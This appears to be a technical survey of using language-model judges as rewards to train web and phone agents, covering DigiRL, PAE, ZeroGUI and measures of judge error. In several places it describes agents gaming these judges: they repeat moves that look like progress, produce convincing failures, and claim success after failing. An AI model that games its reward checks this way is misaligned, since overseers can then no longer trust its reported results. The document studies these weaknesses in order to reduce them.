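# Language-model judges as reward for training web and computer-use agents

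## How a model's verdict becomes a reward

Web and computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out written instructions by operating ordinary software. They read a web page, phone screen or desktop and respond with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Each agent is built around a language model, usually one that also accepts images. Developers can train the model on recordings of people at work, but these are expensive to collect and become outdated when a site changes its layout. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable.

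The rules of a board game determine the score, but a shopping site doesn't provide one when an agent completes an errand. Researchers have two practical alternatives to having a person watch every attempt. They can write a program that tests whether the agent succeeded at that particular task, or they can give the record of the attempt to a second model, the judge, and use its verdict as the score.

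### One task and its record

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a code-hosting service and a Reddit-style discussion forum, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC".

Along with that instruction, the agent gets a first observation containing the page's address, the open tabs and the page's content. The content can be a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree, a compact outline that gives each relevant element's role (such as button or link), text and ID number. If the outline shows an "Add to Cart" button with the number 1582, the action `click [1582]` presses it. For the forum task, the agent might open the New York forum, click the button for a new post, type the question and submit it. It gets a new observation after each action. At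 the end, it stops and writes a closing message, perhaps "I have posted your question."

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of the instruction, observations, actions, the agent's written reasoning and its closing claim. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents on live websites. A run ends when the agent calls `done(answer)` or runs out of steps, or when the browser fails. They add a line of text feedback after each action because a screenshot may not show what happened. In one example, the feedback shows that a field contains "New York, NY" although the agent typed something else.

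The agent's final claim that it completed the task is the weakest evidence in the record, because an agent that filled in the form but never submitted it, or that posted to the wrong forum, can make the same claim.

### Checks written as code

A programmatic checker for the forum task does not use that sentence. WebArena's checker finds the address of the latest post, opens the page, extracts the post's text with a line of JavaScript, and tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to that result. Older benchmarks compared an agent's actions with one recorded demonstration, which penalized agents for finding a different route that worked.

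Some tasks produce an answer and leave the site unchanged. For these, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a reference answer written by a person. It checks for an exact match, looks for required phrases, or uses a function called `fuzzy_match`, which calls GPT-4 to decide whether, for example, "2 hour 58 minutes" means the same as "2h58min". So this programmatic benchmark already uses a language model as a judge in some cases, though the judging is easy because the model is given the correct answer.

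*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a whole desktop computer. Each of its 369 tasks has a configuration file that lists a saved virtual machine state to restore, files to download and programs to open. When the agent stops, a clean-up step saves open files or reopens an application. Functions then fetch the evidence, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and an evaluation function compares it with what the task required. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the function checks whether any remain. It returns a number from 0 to 1 at the final step, with fractions for partial success. Building these checks is laborious. Nine authors wrote the set-ups and scripts, which use 134 distinct evaluation functions, and the e-mail program Thunderbird required reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information.

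*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) provides set-up, success-check and tear-down code for 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The checks mostly use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives access to the phone's files, settings and app databases. Many apps store their data in SQLite, a common database format, so the check for "create a calendar event" amounts to looking for a new row. The benchmark picks dates, names and messages at random for each attempt, so the checking code has to work for all of them.

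Such programs make mistakes too. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected their OSWorld runs by hand because the scripts can mislabel them, and *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, lists 13 AndroidWorld tasks with evaluation problems. But a program that checks a calendar database for a new row is not affected by the agent's closing message, however confident it is.

### Where no checker exists

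These benchmarks work because the researchers control the machine. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because they block bots with CAPTCHAs and change their content without warning. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and store their data on the device. A researcher cannot query the order database of somebody else's online shop, or reset it after each of several thousand attempts. The site may also change overnight, and Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* points out that yesterday's correct run then becomes a misleading example.

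Open-ended requests are a separate difficulty, even when you own the server. Code can test whether an agent found the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M, but a request for a nice shirt for a summer wedding has many acceptable answers that nobody can list beforehand.

A third problem is that recorded runs may not include the device's final internal state. Android in the Wild, a dataset of 715,000 phone runs, contains screens and actions but not the phone's internal state at the end of each run. Like most such datasets, it also has no reward. Shi and colleagues wanted judges to inspect the final state of recorded desktop runs, so they had to replay each run's actions on a fresh machine. They kept only tasks whose final state was the same when replayed. This is feasible for a few hundred runs in a controlled environment, but hard to imagine for years-old recordings of commercial apps.

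A judge needs only the record of a run, so it can be used where checkers cannot. The first judges were general-purpose models given a written prompt, and some later ones are trained specifically for judging. The judge of Yang and colleagues receives the instruction, the final answer, three recent screenshots and the list of actions with their feedback, and it must return SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. A short parser converts the verdict to 1 or 0, looking for NOT SUCCESS first because that phrase contains SUCCESS. Fixed rules cover the other cases. A run that never reaches `done` scores 0 without a call to the judge, a run that fails because of repeated malformed actions scores −1, and a run whose judge call timed out can be dropped from the update.

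*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for graphical user interfaces, uses the formal terms of reinforcement learning to separate the environment's state, which includes databases, files and application memory, from the observations, the part that reaches the screen. A checker can inspect the state, whereas a judge that reads the record has only the observations, which depend on the agent's actions. If the agent never opened the page showing that the order failed, the judge has no picture of that page.

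### One score for the run, or one for each step

An outcome reward is a single score for the whole run, usually success or failure. A process reward scores each step, or the progress made so far. Hu and colleagues write the ideal reward at a step as the sum of two terms. The first is 1 if the task is complete at that step and 0 otherwise. The second is λ·φ, where φ rates the action in light of the goal and λ sets the weight of that rating. When λ is zero, only the outcome term remains. An outcome reward can also give partial credit. For example, AndroidWorld gives half a point to an agent that turns on WiFi but fails to open the requested app, and it bases that score on the phone's final state rather than the steps taken.

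Outcome rewards are easier to define than step rewards but harder to learn from, because one score covers a whole run, which Hu and colleagues say typically lasts 50 to 200 steps. Amazon AGI Lab notes that a failed run may contain good navigation up to one late mistake, and that penalizing the whole run discourages the navigation too. The lab therefore gives partial credit for milestones where the check can supply it. Step scores, however, give the judge more chances to be wrong and the agent more to exploit. Hu and colleagues warn that overly dense rewards provoke reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task, for instance by repeating moves that look like progress.

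### From verdict to training

The simplest use of a verdict is as a filter. In behavior cloning, a model learns to produce the next action in a demonstration, given the instruction and the run so far. Filtered behavior cloning uses sampled runs that the judge accepted as demonstrations and discards the rest. Yang and colleagues prepare their agent in a similar way before reinforcement learning, using runs from a larger model. The larger model attempts each task four times, GPT-4.1 judges the attempts, and the researchers keep the shortest accepted run for each task they select. Filtered behavior cloning is stable and easy to build, but the agent learns nothing from rejected runs. When the judge accepts a failed run (a false success), the agent learns to imitate every action in it, just as it would with a successful run.

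Verdicts can also label a fixed collection of successful and failed runs. Training on such a collection is called offline learning, and it is used partly for safety, since an untrained agent on a real computer can delete files or send emails. Offline methods usually rely on the advantage, which is how much better a run turned out than expected. Suppose a second estimate, learned from the same labels, puts the chance of success from a certain screen at 30%. The advantage is then 0.7 if the judge marks the run a success and −0.3 if it marks it a failure. Advantage-weighted learning imitates recorded actions more strongly the higher their advantage, so a surprising success counts for more than a routine one. Hu and colleagues cite the phone agent DigiRL as a case where this weighting made recordings full of mis-taps and hesitations useful for training. A wrong label distorts both the recorded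 outcome and the expectation it is compared with.

In online learning the agent produces new runs, the judge scores them, the agent's parameters change, and the cycle starts again. Yang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate estimate of expected success. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the other attempts supply the expectation:

A = (R − μ) / σ

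A run's advantage is A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the judge accepts one run in a group of five, that run gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the accepted run has an advantage of 2 and each rejected run has an advantage of −0.5.

That single number applies to every token (word fragment) the agent wrote during the run, including both its reasoning and its actions. A positive advantage makes all of these tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable, while a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The formula does not distinguish a decisive click from the pointless scroll before it. The hope is that useful actions appear more often in accepted runs than in rejected ones, so that over many groups they become more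 probable overall.

There seem to be reasonable arguments both for and against scaling down the contribution of long runs. An earlier multi-turn version of GRPO divides each run's contribution by its number of steps. Yang and colleagues drop the division because it weakens the signal from hard tasks that need many steps. Amazon AGI Lab, however, recommends normalization of this general kind because long failures otherwise dominate the update.

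If all five runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group carries no information, so Yang and colleagues discard it. A group of five failed runs is therefore discarded if the judge scores every run correctly. But if the judge mistakenly accepts one of them, the group stays in training, and the false success gets an advantage of 2, the same as a lone real success would get.

### How to measure a judge

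To find out how often this happens, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with labels they trust more, from people or from checkers. The choice of measure matters because agents in training often fail most of the time. If 15 of 100 runs succeed, and a judge accepts 90% of the successful runs and 10% of the failed ones, it accepts 22 runs on average, of which 13.5 are successes and 8.5 are failures.

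| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 90% |
| Recall | share of successful runs that the judge accepts | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of failed runs that the judge accepts | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of failed runs that the judge rejects | 90% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that really succeeded | 61% |
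| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |

This judge is 90% accurate, but about 39% of the runs it rewards are failures. It accepts 10% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones, so it isn't lenient in the sense of making the first error more often than the second. The accepted runs include many failures because 85 of these 100 runs failed. Plain accuracy is the least useful measure here, since a judge that rejects everything would score 85% and teach the agent nothing. Balanced accuracy would give that judge only 50%, but it doesn't measure what share of accepted runs are failures. For filtered behavior cloning, precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, is the first number to look at because the accepted runs are the training set.

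The judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, even when both of the judge's error rates stay fixed. If the agent succeeds in 50 runs of 100, only 10% of the rewarded runs are failures, but if it succeeds in 5, the same error rates raise that figure to 68%. The reward is therefore least reliable on hard tasks and early in training, when the agent has the most to learn.

The error rates may also change during training, because researchers measure them on a given sample of runs and training changes the runs. Amazon AGI Lab warns that if a check rewards tasks that were not done, the algorithm will optimize for that noise. Suppose the 10% of failures that the judge passes share a feature, such as a confident closing message. Rewarding them makes that feature more common, and the false-positive rate on later runs can be well above the one in the table.

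## Phone agents trained on a prompted judge: DigiRL

Two papers with four authors in common set the pattern of using a prompted model's judgments to choose what an agent learns from. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used general-purpose models to judge finished runs and measured how often the verdicts matched those of people and programmatic checkers. Two months later, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used such a judge as the only source of reward for an agent that operates an Android phone.

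### Two designs for a judge

Pan and colleagues' judges receive the instruction, the agent's actions and a screenshot. They write out their reasoning and finish with a line containing "success" or "failure". Under the prompt for web tasks, the agent's reply has to contain the answer if the user asked for information. If the user asked to reach a page or change its content, the judge should ignore the reply and look at the page. The prompt also includes a warning that skipped steps can mean failure. For example, if the user wants a shop's most-searched items and the agent never sorted the list, the run has probably failed, even if the reply looks reasonable.

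In the end-to-end design, a single model does all of this. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Their caption-then-reason design splits the job between two models. Qwen-VL-chat, a smaller open-weight model, describes the screenshot in writing, and a text-only language model (GPT-4 or the open-weight Mixtral) reaches the verdict from that description. Anyone can read the description to see what the verdict was based on, and with Mixtral the whole judge runs on the researchers' own machines. Qwen-VL-chat described screens poorly at first, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions by GPT-4V, after correcting or removing the obviously wrong descriptions by hand.

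The captioner never sees the instruction. Pan and colleagues found that including it made hallucinations worse, with the captioner describing things that would have mattered for the task but weren't on the screen. Such errors are especially serious because an invented order confirmation leads the judge to mark a failed task as successful. Without the instruction, though, the captioner has no basis for choosing which details to keep. In one of their examples, the description left out the driving time on a map page and gave the public transport time instead. Clicks are also hard to judge, because a model that has only a description of the screen can't tell what a pair of coordinates refers to.

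In most of the experiments, the judge receives only the last screenshot and the list of actions. Adding earlier screens didn't improve the verdicts in preliminary tests, and Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty models of the time had with long inputs. Using one screenshot also keeps the judge cheap to run, but if something appeared halfway through a run and then left the screen, the judge has only the action list as evidence of it.

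### Agreement with checkers and with people

Pan and colleagues tested the judges against WebArena's own checkers on a GPT-4 agent's runs, and against human judgments on Android runs for 120 tasks.

| Judge | WebArena, agreement with checkers | Android, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner + Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Captioner + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Qwen-VL-chat alone | 68.0% | 70.2% |

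The agreement rates in the WebArena column are less impressive than they look because the agent rarely succeeded. Its published success rate was 14.4%, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the checkers about 85% of the time, more often than any judge in the table.

That comparison also limits precision. The captioner with GPT-4 was wrong on 17.9% of runs, while only about 14.4% of runs were real successes. Its errors were either false successes or rejected real successes, and each rejected success also meant one fewer correct acceptance. Whatever the mix of errors, its false successes therefore outnumbered its correct acceptances by about 3.5% of all runs, so fewer than half of the runs it accepted had succeeded. Some of the disagreements may not have been caused by the judge. Pan and colleagues inspected 30 wrong verdicts from each judge and traced about 30% of those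 from the GPT-4-based judges to ambiguous tasks or success criteria, and about half to faulty reasoning. About 10% of the correct verdicts also came with wrong reasoning.

The judges agreed with human reviewers better on Android. The tasks there came from the Android in the Wild dataset, and the runs came from three agents and the dataset's human demonstrators. All the main judges ranked these four sources in the same order as people did. The older measure, which counts how many of an agent's actions match a demonstration, put two of the agents in the wrong order. The reviewers also found that about 36% of the human demonstrations had failed, often because the person stopped early or did the wrong task, which is a decent argument for using a judge even where demonstrations exist.

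### Retrying and filtering

Pan and colleagues first used the verdicts without training anything, through an existing technique called Reflexion. When the judge rejects an attempt, the agent writes a possible explanation of the failure and tries again with that note in its prompt, for up to three rounds. The GPT-4 agent solved 15.6% of the WebArena tasks without retries. Using GPT-4V as the judge raised this by 29% in relative terms, to about 20%, and using the captioner with Mixtral raised it by 16%, to about 18%. These success rates were measured by WebArena's checkers, not by the judge.

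Even a judge with such low precision helped with retrying, because when it accepts a failed attempt, the agent only keeps a failure it would have kept anyway. Rejecting a success does more damage, because the agent then has to redo a finished task, and Pan and colleagues report that this nearly always ends in failure. A lenient judge therefore does less harm in retrying than in training.

Pan and colleagues trained their agents with filtered behavior cloning, filtering individual steps. The captioner and Mixtral classified each step as reaching the goal, moving toward it, moving away from it, or unclear, and the agent imitated only steps in the first two classes. There was almost no training data for the iPhone, so they wrote 132 tasks for Apple's built-in apps, using 80 for training and 52 for testing. They collected 737 runs on the training tasks with CogAgent, an 18-billion-parameter agent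 that had learned mainly from web and Android demonstrations. CogAgent solved 8 of the 52 test tasks (15%) before training and 14 (27%) after it, which is the 75% relative gain the paper reports.

In a control experiment, CogAgent trained on all its own steps without a filter and solved 11 tasks, so the judge accounts for only three of the six extra successes. A larger experiment on Android is more convincing. Auto-UI, a much smaller agent, solved 15 of 96 test tasks at the start, 18.9 on average after unfiltered training and 26 after filtered training. Pan and colleagues don't state whether people or a judge scored the test runs in either experiment. They had people check 50 of the judge's verdicts on steps from the iPhone runs, and the checkers agreed with 43.

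### The judge as the only reward

Filtered cloning happens once, on a fixed batch of runs. Bai and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps practising on live websites. They trained an agent on runs from June 1 to 3, 2024, and tested it from June 7 to 11. The frozen agent got steadily worse as sites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training on fresh runs maintained its performance. A judge can keep scoring runs through these changes without being rewritten, whereas checkers would need rewriting too often to be practical.

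The agent, a 1.3-billion-parameter model called Auto-UI, practiced on Android emulators, which are software copies of a phone. It saw the last two screenshots and could tap, swipe, type or press a few special keys. Bai and colleagues ran up to 64 emulators at once, spread over several machines, and restarted any that crashed. With 64 processors, this setup produced 1.74 runs a minute, compared with 0.74 when all the emulators shared one machine.

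Bai and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and prompted it with example screenshots that people had labeled. They asked it what one should expect to see if the task were complete, and then whether the screenshot shows that. In one example, the task is "Go to bestbuy.com" but the agent has only typed that address into Google, so the screenshot is labeled a failure.

This judge receives even less than the earlier ones, only the instruction and one screenshot, but it gives a verdict after every action. The first "success" gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the run. If the agent uses up its steps without one, the reward is 0. An agent that reaches the right page but would have left it on a later step gets full credit, because the run has already ended. Judging every step also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakenly accepted 1% of unfinished screens, and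 these mistakes were independent, it would accept about 18% of failed 20-step runs.

### Choosing what to imitate

Bai and colleagues start from advantage-weighted regression, in which each recorded action gets the weight

w = exp(A / β)

A is the action's advantage, and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β = 0.5, an advantage of 0.7 gives a weight of about 4.1 and an advantage of −0.3 gives about 0.55. The agent copies the better action roughly seven times as strongly, but no action gets a negative weight, which keeps training stable. DigiRL simplifies this by giving full weight to actions above a threshold and dropping the others. In DigiRL's tests, this did about as well as the best-tuned exponential version, and it doesn't require tuning β.

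DigiRL uses two value functions, small networks that estimate the chance of success, to select training data. The instruction-level function estimates the chance of success for a whole task. Each run's score is its reward minus this estimate, which measures how surprising the result was. If the function predicts a 95% chance of success at "Go to costco.com", a success scores only 0.05, while a success at a search task with a predicted chance of 20% scores 0.8. The agent trains on the stored runs with the highest scores, so easy tasks drop out as it masters them and harder ones take their place. Bai and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

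The step-level function looks for useful actions inside a run. For any step before the last, the advantage is

A = λᵏ·r + (1 − λᵏ·r)·(V′ − V)

where r is the final verdict (1 or 0), k is the number of steps still to come, λ is 0.5, and V and V′ are the estimated chances of success before and after the action. Suppose the judge accepts a run and an action three steps from the end raised the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. Its advantage is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2, or 0.30. An action at the same point that lowered the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 gets −0.05. The threshold is 1 divided by the step limit, which is 0.05 for a 20-step task, so the agent imitates the first action and ignores the second. Filtered cloning of whole runs would have copied both.

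Both networks learn from the judge's verdicts, so they predict whether the judge will accept an attempt, not whether it succeeds. The curriculum could even make wrong verdicts more influential. If the judge wrongly accepts an attempt at a task that the agent almost never completes, the attempt scores close to 1 because success was unlikely, and it goes to the top of the training set.

### Results, scored by the same judge

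Bai and colleagues trained and tested agents on two groups of tasks from Android in the Wild. General tasks involve answering questions and simple app use, such as finding flights from Barcelona to Boston. Web Shopping tasks involve opening a shop's site, searching and selecting a result. The limit is 10 steps for General tasks and 20 for Web Shopping tasks, and each group has 96 test tasks. The two agents trained online began with about 500 recorded runs and then collected about 1,000 more.

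| Agent | Web Shopping | General |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI before this training | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| CogAgent | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Auto-UI with online filtered cloning | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| Auto-UI with DigiRL | 67.2% | 71.9% |

The small agent ended up well ahead of CogAgent, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. Most of the improvement came from practice with a judge rather than the choice of algorithm. On Web Shopping, filtered cloning accounts for 40 of the 49.5 points gained. DigiRL added another 9.4 points, or about nine test tasks, averaged over two training runs. When both methods used only recorded runs, they tied at 45.8% on Web Shopping, though DigiRL was ahead on General.

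Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored the test runs, using the same prompts. The 67.2% is therefore the share of runs that the judge accepted, and the agent, unlike CogAgent, had been trained to win that judge's acceptance.

In a follow-up paper, *Digi-Q*, the same group (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran online DigiRL and got 74.5% on General but only 57.3% on Web Shopping, mainly because newegg.com had begun to block the agent and costco.com no longer let it press Enter. The untrained Auto-UI scored 25.0% this time, so the gain on Web Shopping shrank from 49.5 points to about 32. *Digi-Q* also suggests that using the verdicts well matters as much as having them. It compared two training methods on recorded Web Shopping runs, with the same value estimates. Advantage-weighted regression left the agent at 19.4%, below its starting score, while ranking 16 candidate actions and imitating the best one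 brought it to 58.0%.

### What an average error of 2.8% measures

To check the judge, Bai and colleagues had people assess each agent's attempts and compared the resulting success rates with the judge's. For agents trained more than once, they checked the training run that the judge had rated highest, since that was where it was most likely to have been too generous. The success rates differed by 2.8% on average and by less than 3% for almost every agent, which is too little to explain DigiRL's 28.7-point lead over CogAgent.

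The error is small on these tasks partly because the goal of a search task is a screen of search results, so one screenshot holds nearly all the evidence and there is no hidden order or database entry to verify. The shopping instructions also follow a few fixed templates, and the examples in the judge's prompt have the same form. DigiRL removed Amazon and all tasks that add items to a cart, since these often trigger CAPTCHAs, and reports also adapting the set to make it easy for the judge to evaluate. The judge was less precise on the General tasks, which have freer wording.

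But the 2.8% is a difference between two totals, so wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes cancel out. Suppose an agent attempts 96 tasks, and people count 62 successes while the judge counts 64, a gap of about 2 percentage points. The judge may have accepted two failures and made no other mistake, or it may have accepted 15 failures and rejected 13 successes. In the second case, it accepted 44% of the failed runs, and 23% of the runs it rewarded were failures. Averaging over several agents obscures these errors further, because an agent trained against the judge may produce more convincing failures than the others.

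Verdicts on individual runs would answer the question. The closest figures come from Pan and colleagues, whose better judges disagreed with people on 7 to 10% of Android runs, although they used other models and a wider range of tasks. The judge in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) matched human labels on 618 of 666 runs on real devices (92.8%).

Even agreement on individual runs can hide a lenient judge. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in closed-source phone apps, tested the same judge with several models. Each model correctly accepted between 175 and 195 runs, but the number of failed runs accepted as successes ranged from 86 with Gemini 3 Pro to 279 with GPT-4o. Most of the runs GPT-4o accepted were therefore failures. The models usually made these errors because they missed a small detail, such as the wrong item in an order. Later measurements on harder desktop runs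 show the same leniency.

If the two error rates are known, it is possible to adjust the reward for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained desktop agents on a judge that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. They set aside a third of their own tasks, labeled the outcomes, and estimated the judge's false-positive rate f and the share m of real successes that it misses. The corrected reward is

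R = (v − f) / (1 − f − m)

where v is the verdict, 1 or 0. If both rates are 10%, an accepted run earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125, and the average reward comes out at exactly 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures. With a separate agent for each operating system, the corrected reward beat the raw verdicts by 5.1 points on average over three benchmarks, and by only 1.4 points on OSWorld.

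It's not obvious why this works. The correction shifts and rescales all rewards in the same way, so a false success still gets the same reward as a real one. GRPO's normalization would cancel the change. Sumyk and Kosovan use a different algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), but they acknowledge that such rescaling makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. The gain may therefore come from the size of the updates. They also list as a limitation their assumption that both error rates stay fixed during training.

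## Training on invented tasks without a checker: PAE and ZeroGUI

DigiRL replaced programmatic checkers with a judge, but people still wrote the instructions its agent practiced on. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to write the instructions too. A proposer model invents tasks for a website, the agent attempts them, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. The agent trains on the attempts the judge accepted, then tries again. Nobody writes a success condition for the practice tasks, either as code or as a reference answer.

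Training on invented tasks without a checker can only work if models are better at thinking up tasks and recognizing finished ones than at doing them. That seems plausible for tasks like online shopping. A model can easily think up the task of adding a particular product to the cart, and a screenshot of the cart shows whether the product is there, but finding it may take many steps.

### Writing tasks that a judge can settle

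For well-known sites, PAE's proposer (Claude 3 Sonnet) gets the site's name and one example task, a request for the price and specifications of Apple's latest Mac Studio. It never opens the site. A model can infer less from the names of WebArena's self-hosted sites, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that adds screenshots from ten tasks they carried out on each site.

The proposer has to write 25 varied tasks at a time. Each should take three to seven steps, work without signing in, and always be possible for a person to complete. Success must also be clear from the agent's answer and the last three screenshots, because the judge receives only these and the instruction. This requirement makes the tasks easier to judge, but it excludes those whose result doesn't appear on the final screens. The proposer wrote 100,000 tasks for the live sites and 30,000 for the WebArena sites.

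Claude 3 Sonnet is also the judge in the main experiments. Its prompt warns that the agent will probably make up answers, and tells the judge to reject any claim the screenshots don't confirm. The judge must also reject results that are close but wrong, such as a place similar to the one named in the task.

The proposer and the judge both stay frozen while the agent trains. Improving the proposer would require knowing what real users ask for, and improving the judge would require correct verdicts. PAE assumes that neither is available during training. Freezing the judge also keeps the standard for success constant between rounds, but the judge's systematic errors persist too, and the agent has many rounds in which to find them.

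*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for desktops and phones. Its proposer, GPT-4o, receives example tasks and a screenshot of a random starting state. It writes ten desktop tasks at once, such as setting a video's playback speed to 1.5. Both the examples and writing several tasks at once seem to help. On test tasks from three OSWorld applications, the trained agent succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the proposer had no examples and 24.1% when it wrote one task at a time.

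### Learning from the accepted runs

PAE's agents are the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6, an open-weight vision-language model. Neither could do web tasks at first, so they would have received almost no reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on 11,220 runs that Claude 3 Sonnet had produced on 85 other websites. They used all of these runs, although the judge accepted only about a quarter of them.

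After that, the agent learns by filtered behavior cloning, making 4,096 attempts of up to ten steps on the live sites in each round. It imitates the written reasoning as well as the actions. An agent that produced actions without reasoning also improved on the proposed tasks, but did much worse on test tasks written by people.

Zhou and colleagues tested mainly on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, using 557 of its tasks across 13 sites. WebArena Easy combines 108 of WebArena's map tasks with 100 simpler tasks for WebArena's forum and shop.

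| Agent | Practiced live sites | Other live sites | WebArena Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, fine-tuned only | 14.9% | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-7B with PAE | 22.3% | 16.3% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-34B, fine-tuned only | 22.2% | 16.1% | not tested |
| LLaVA-34B with PAE | 33.0% | 21.4% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.4% | 25.0% | 36.0% |

The 6.6-point gain on WebArena is the most reliable evidence because programmatic checkers scored those runs. On the live sites used for training, the scorer was Claude 3 Sonnet, the same model that had supplied the reward. Five PhD students checked 200 runs per agent on those sites and disagreed with the model on 8.6% of them. Their success rates differed from the model's by only 1.7 points on average, so its false successes and false failures must have nearly canceled out. About 4% of all runs would then be false successes, or roughly a fifth of the runs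 the judge accepts from an agent with a 22% success rate.

The test on other live sites used 500 tasks, also written by Claude 3 Sonnet, on 85 sites where the agents had not practiced with PAE. The agents may have seen some of these sites during their initial fine-tuning, since it also used 85 websites and the paper lists both sets in the same appendix. But the agents with and without PAE had the same fine-tuning, so it can't explain the gains of 7.2 and 5.3 points.

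To test whether PAE simply passed Claude's abilities on to a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B as both proposer and judge. Qwen2-VL-7B solves only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks itself, but the LLaVA agent trained on its tasks and verdicts improved from 18.0% to 23.1%. This supports the idea that judging a task is easier than doing it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of limitations, where Zhou and colleagues write that open-weight models are unreliable judges and that they had to rely on proprietary ones.

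Two other kinds of reward did worse than a single verdict on the outcome. In one experiment, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a programmatic check for each proposed task, but the checks often required the agent to reach web addresses that the model had made up, so most tasks were impossible to pass. In the other, Claude 3 Sonnet judged every step, and the agent was trained to imitate the approved ones. The model approved steps too readily, and the agent performed worse than before training.

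### What the judge should see

PAE's judge needs the agent's answer because many of PAE's tasks are questions. Yang and colleagues removed all of the agent's text from the input to ZeroGUI's judge because an agent may report success after failing, and this may mislead the judge. ZeroGUI's judge gets the instruction and every screenshot from the run, since some results are only clear after comparing the screens before and after an action.

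The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model hosted on the researchers' own machines. It judges each run four times, with random sampling so that the verdicts can differ. The agent gets a reward of 1 if all four verdicts are "success" and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues labeled a sample of runs by hand to evaluate several versions of the judge. They also trained a separate agent on the rewards from each version.

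| What the judge receives, and the voting rule | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text, one verdict | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

When the judge saw only the last screenshot, its precision was 47.5% and its recall 40.4%. Adding the agent's text helped it recognize more real successes but, judging from the figures, also led it to mistake about 76% more failures for successes. Unanimous voting cut such mistakes by about 40% and correct acceptances by only 17%.

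That small loss of correct acceptances also suggests a limit to voting. If each real success had a 61.7% chance of acceptance independently on each query, only 14% would pass all four. But 51.1% did, so the judge usually gives the same run the same verdict each time. Voting can remove inconsistent errors but not repeated ones, a problem that also appears in later tests with several judges.

Yang and colleagues conclude that false successes damage training more than missed successes do. The table is consistent with this, since the judge with the highest recall produced the worst agent. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the agents differ by only 1.6 points from one version to the next and the tasks come from three applications.

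Even with unanimous voting, 38.5% of the rewarded runs in the sample were failures. Training on these rewards still raised the OSWorld success rate of the agent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, from 17.7% to 20.2%, as measured by the benchmark's checkers. The training used GRPO with 64 attempts per task and had two stages. The first stage raised the rate to only 18.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. In the second, the agent practiced on the test tasks themselves, with the judge's verdicts as reward. On AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, both stages together raised the success rate from 45.7% to 47.5%, with a standard deviation of about two points.

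With the same judge, GRPO did better than imitation. It reached 27.2% on the three applications, compared with 24.5% for filtered cloning on fresh runs and 22.4% on one fixed batch. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what GRPO learns from rejected runs.

### Using the steps of a failed run

A rejected run can teach the agent more if the judge also finds where it went wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a judge to do this in *SEAgent*, after finding that existing open-weight models couldn't follow long runs. On OSWorld runs, GPT-4o's precision rose from 46.3% with only the last screenshot to 74.6% with all of them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's precision fell from 41.5% to 26.8%, perhaps because its training included too few long sequences of large images. ZeroGUI found the opposite with a smaller model from the same family, so the effect of extra screenshots probably also depends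 on the prompt and the runs.

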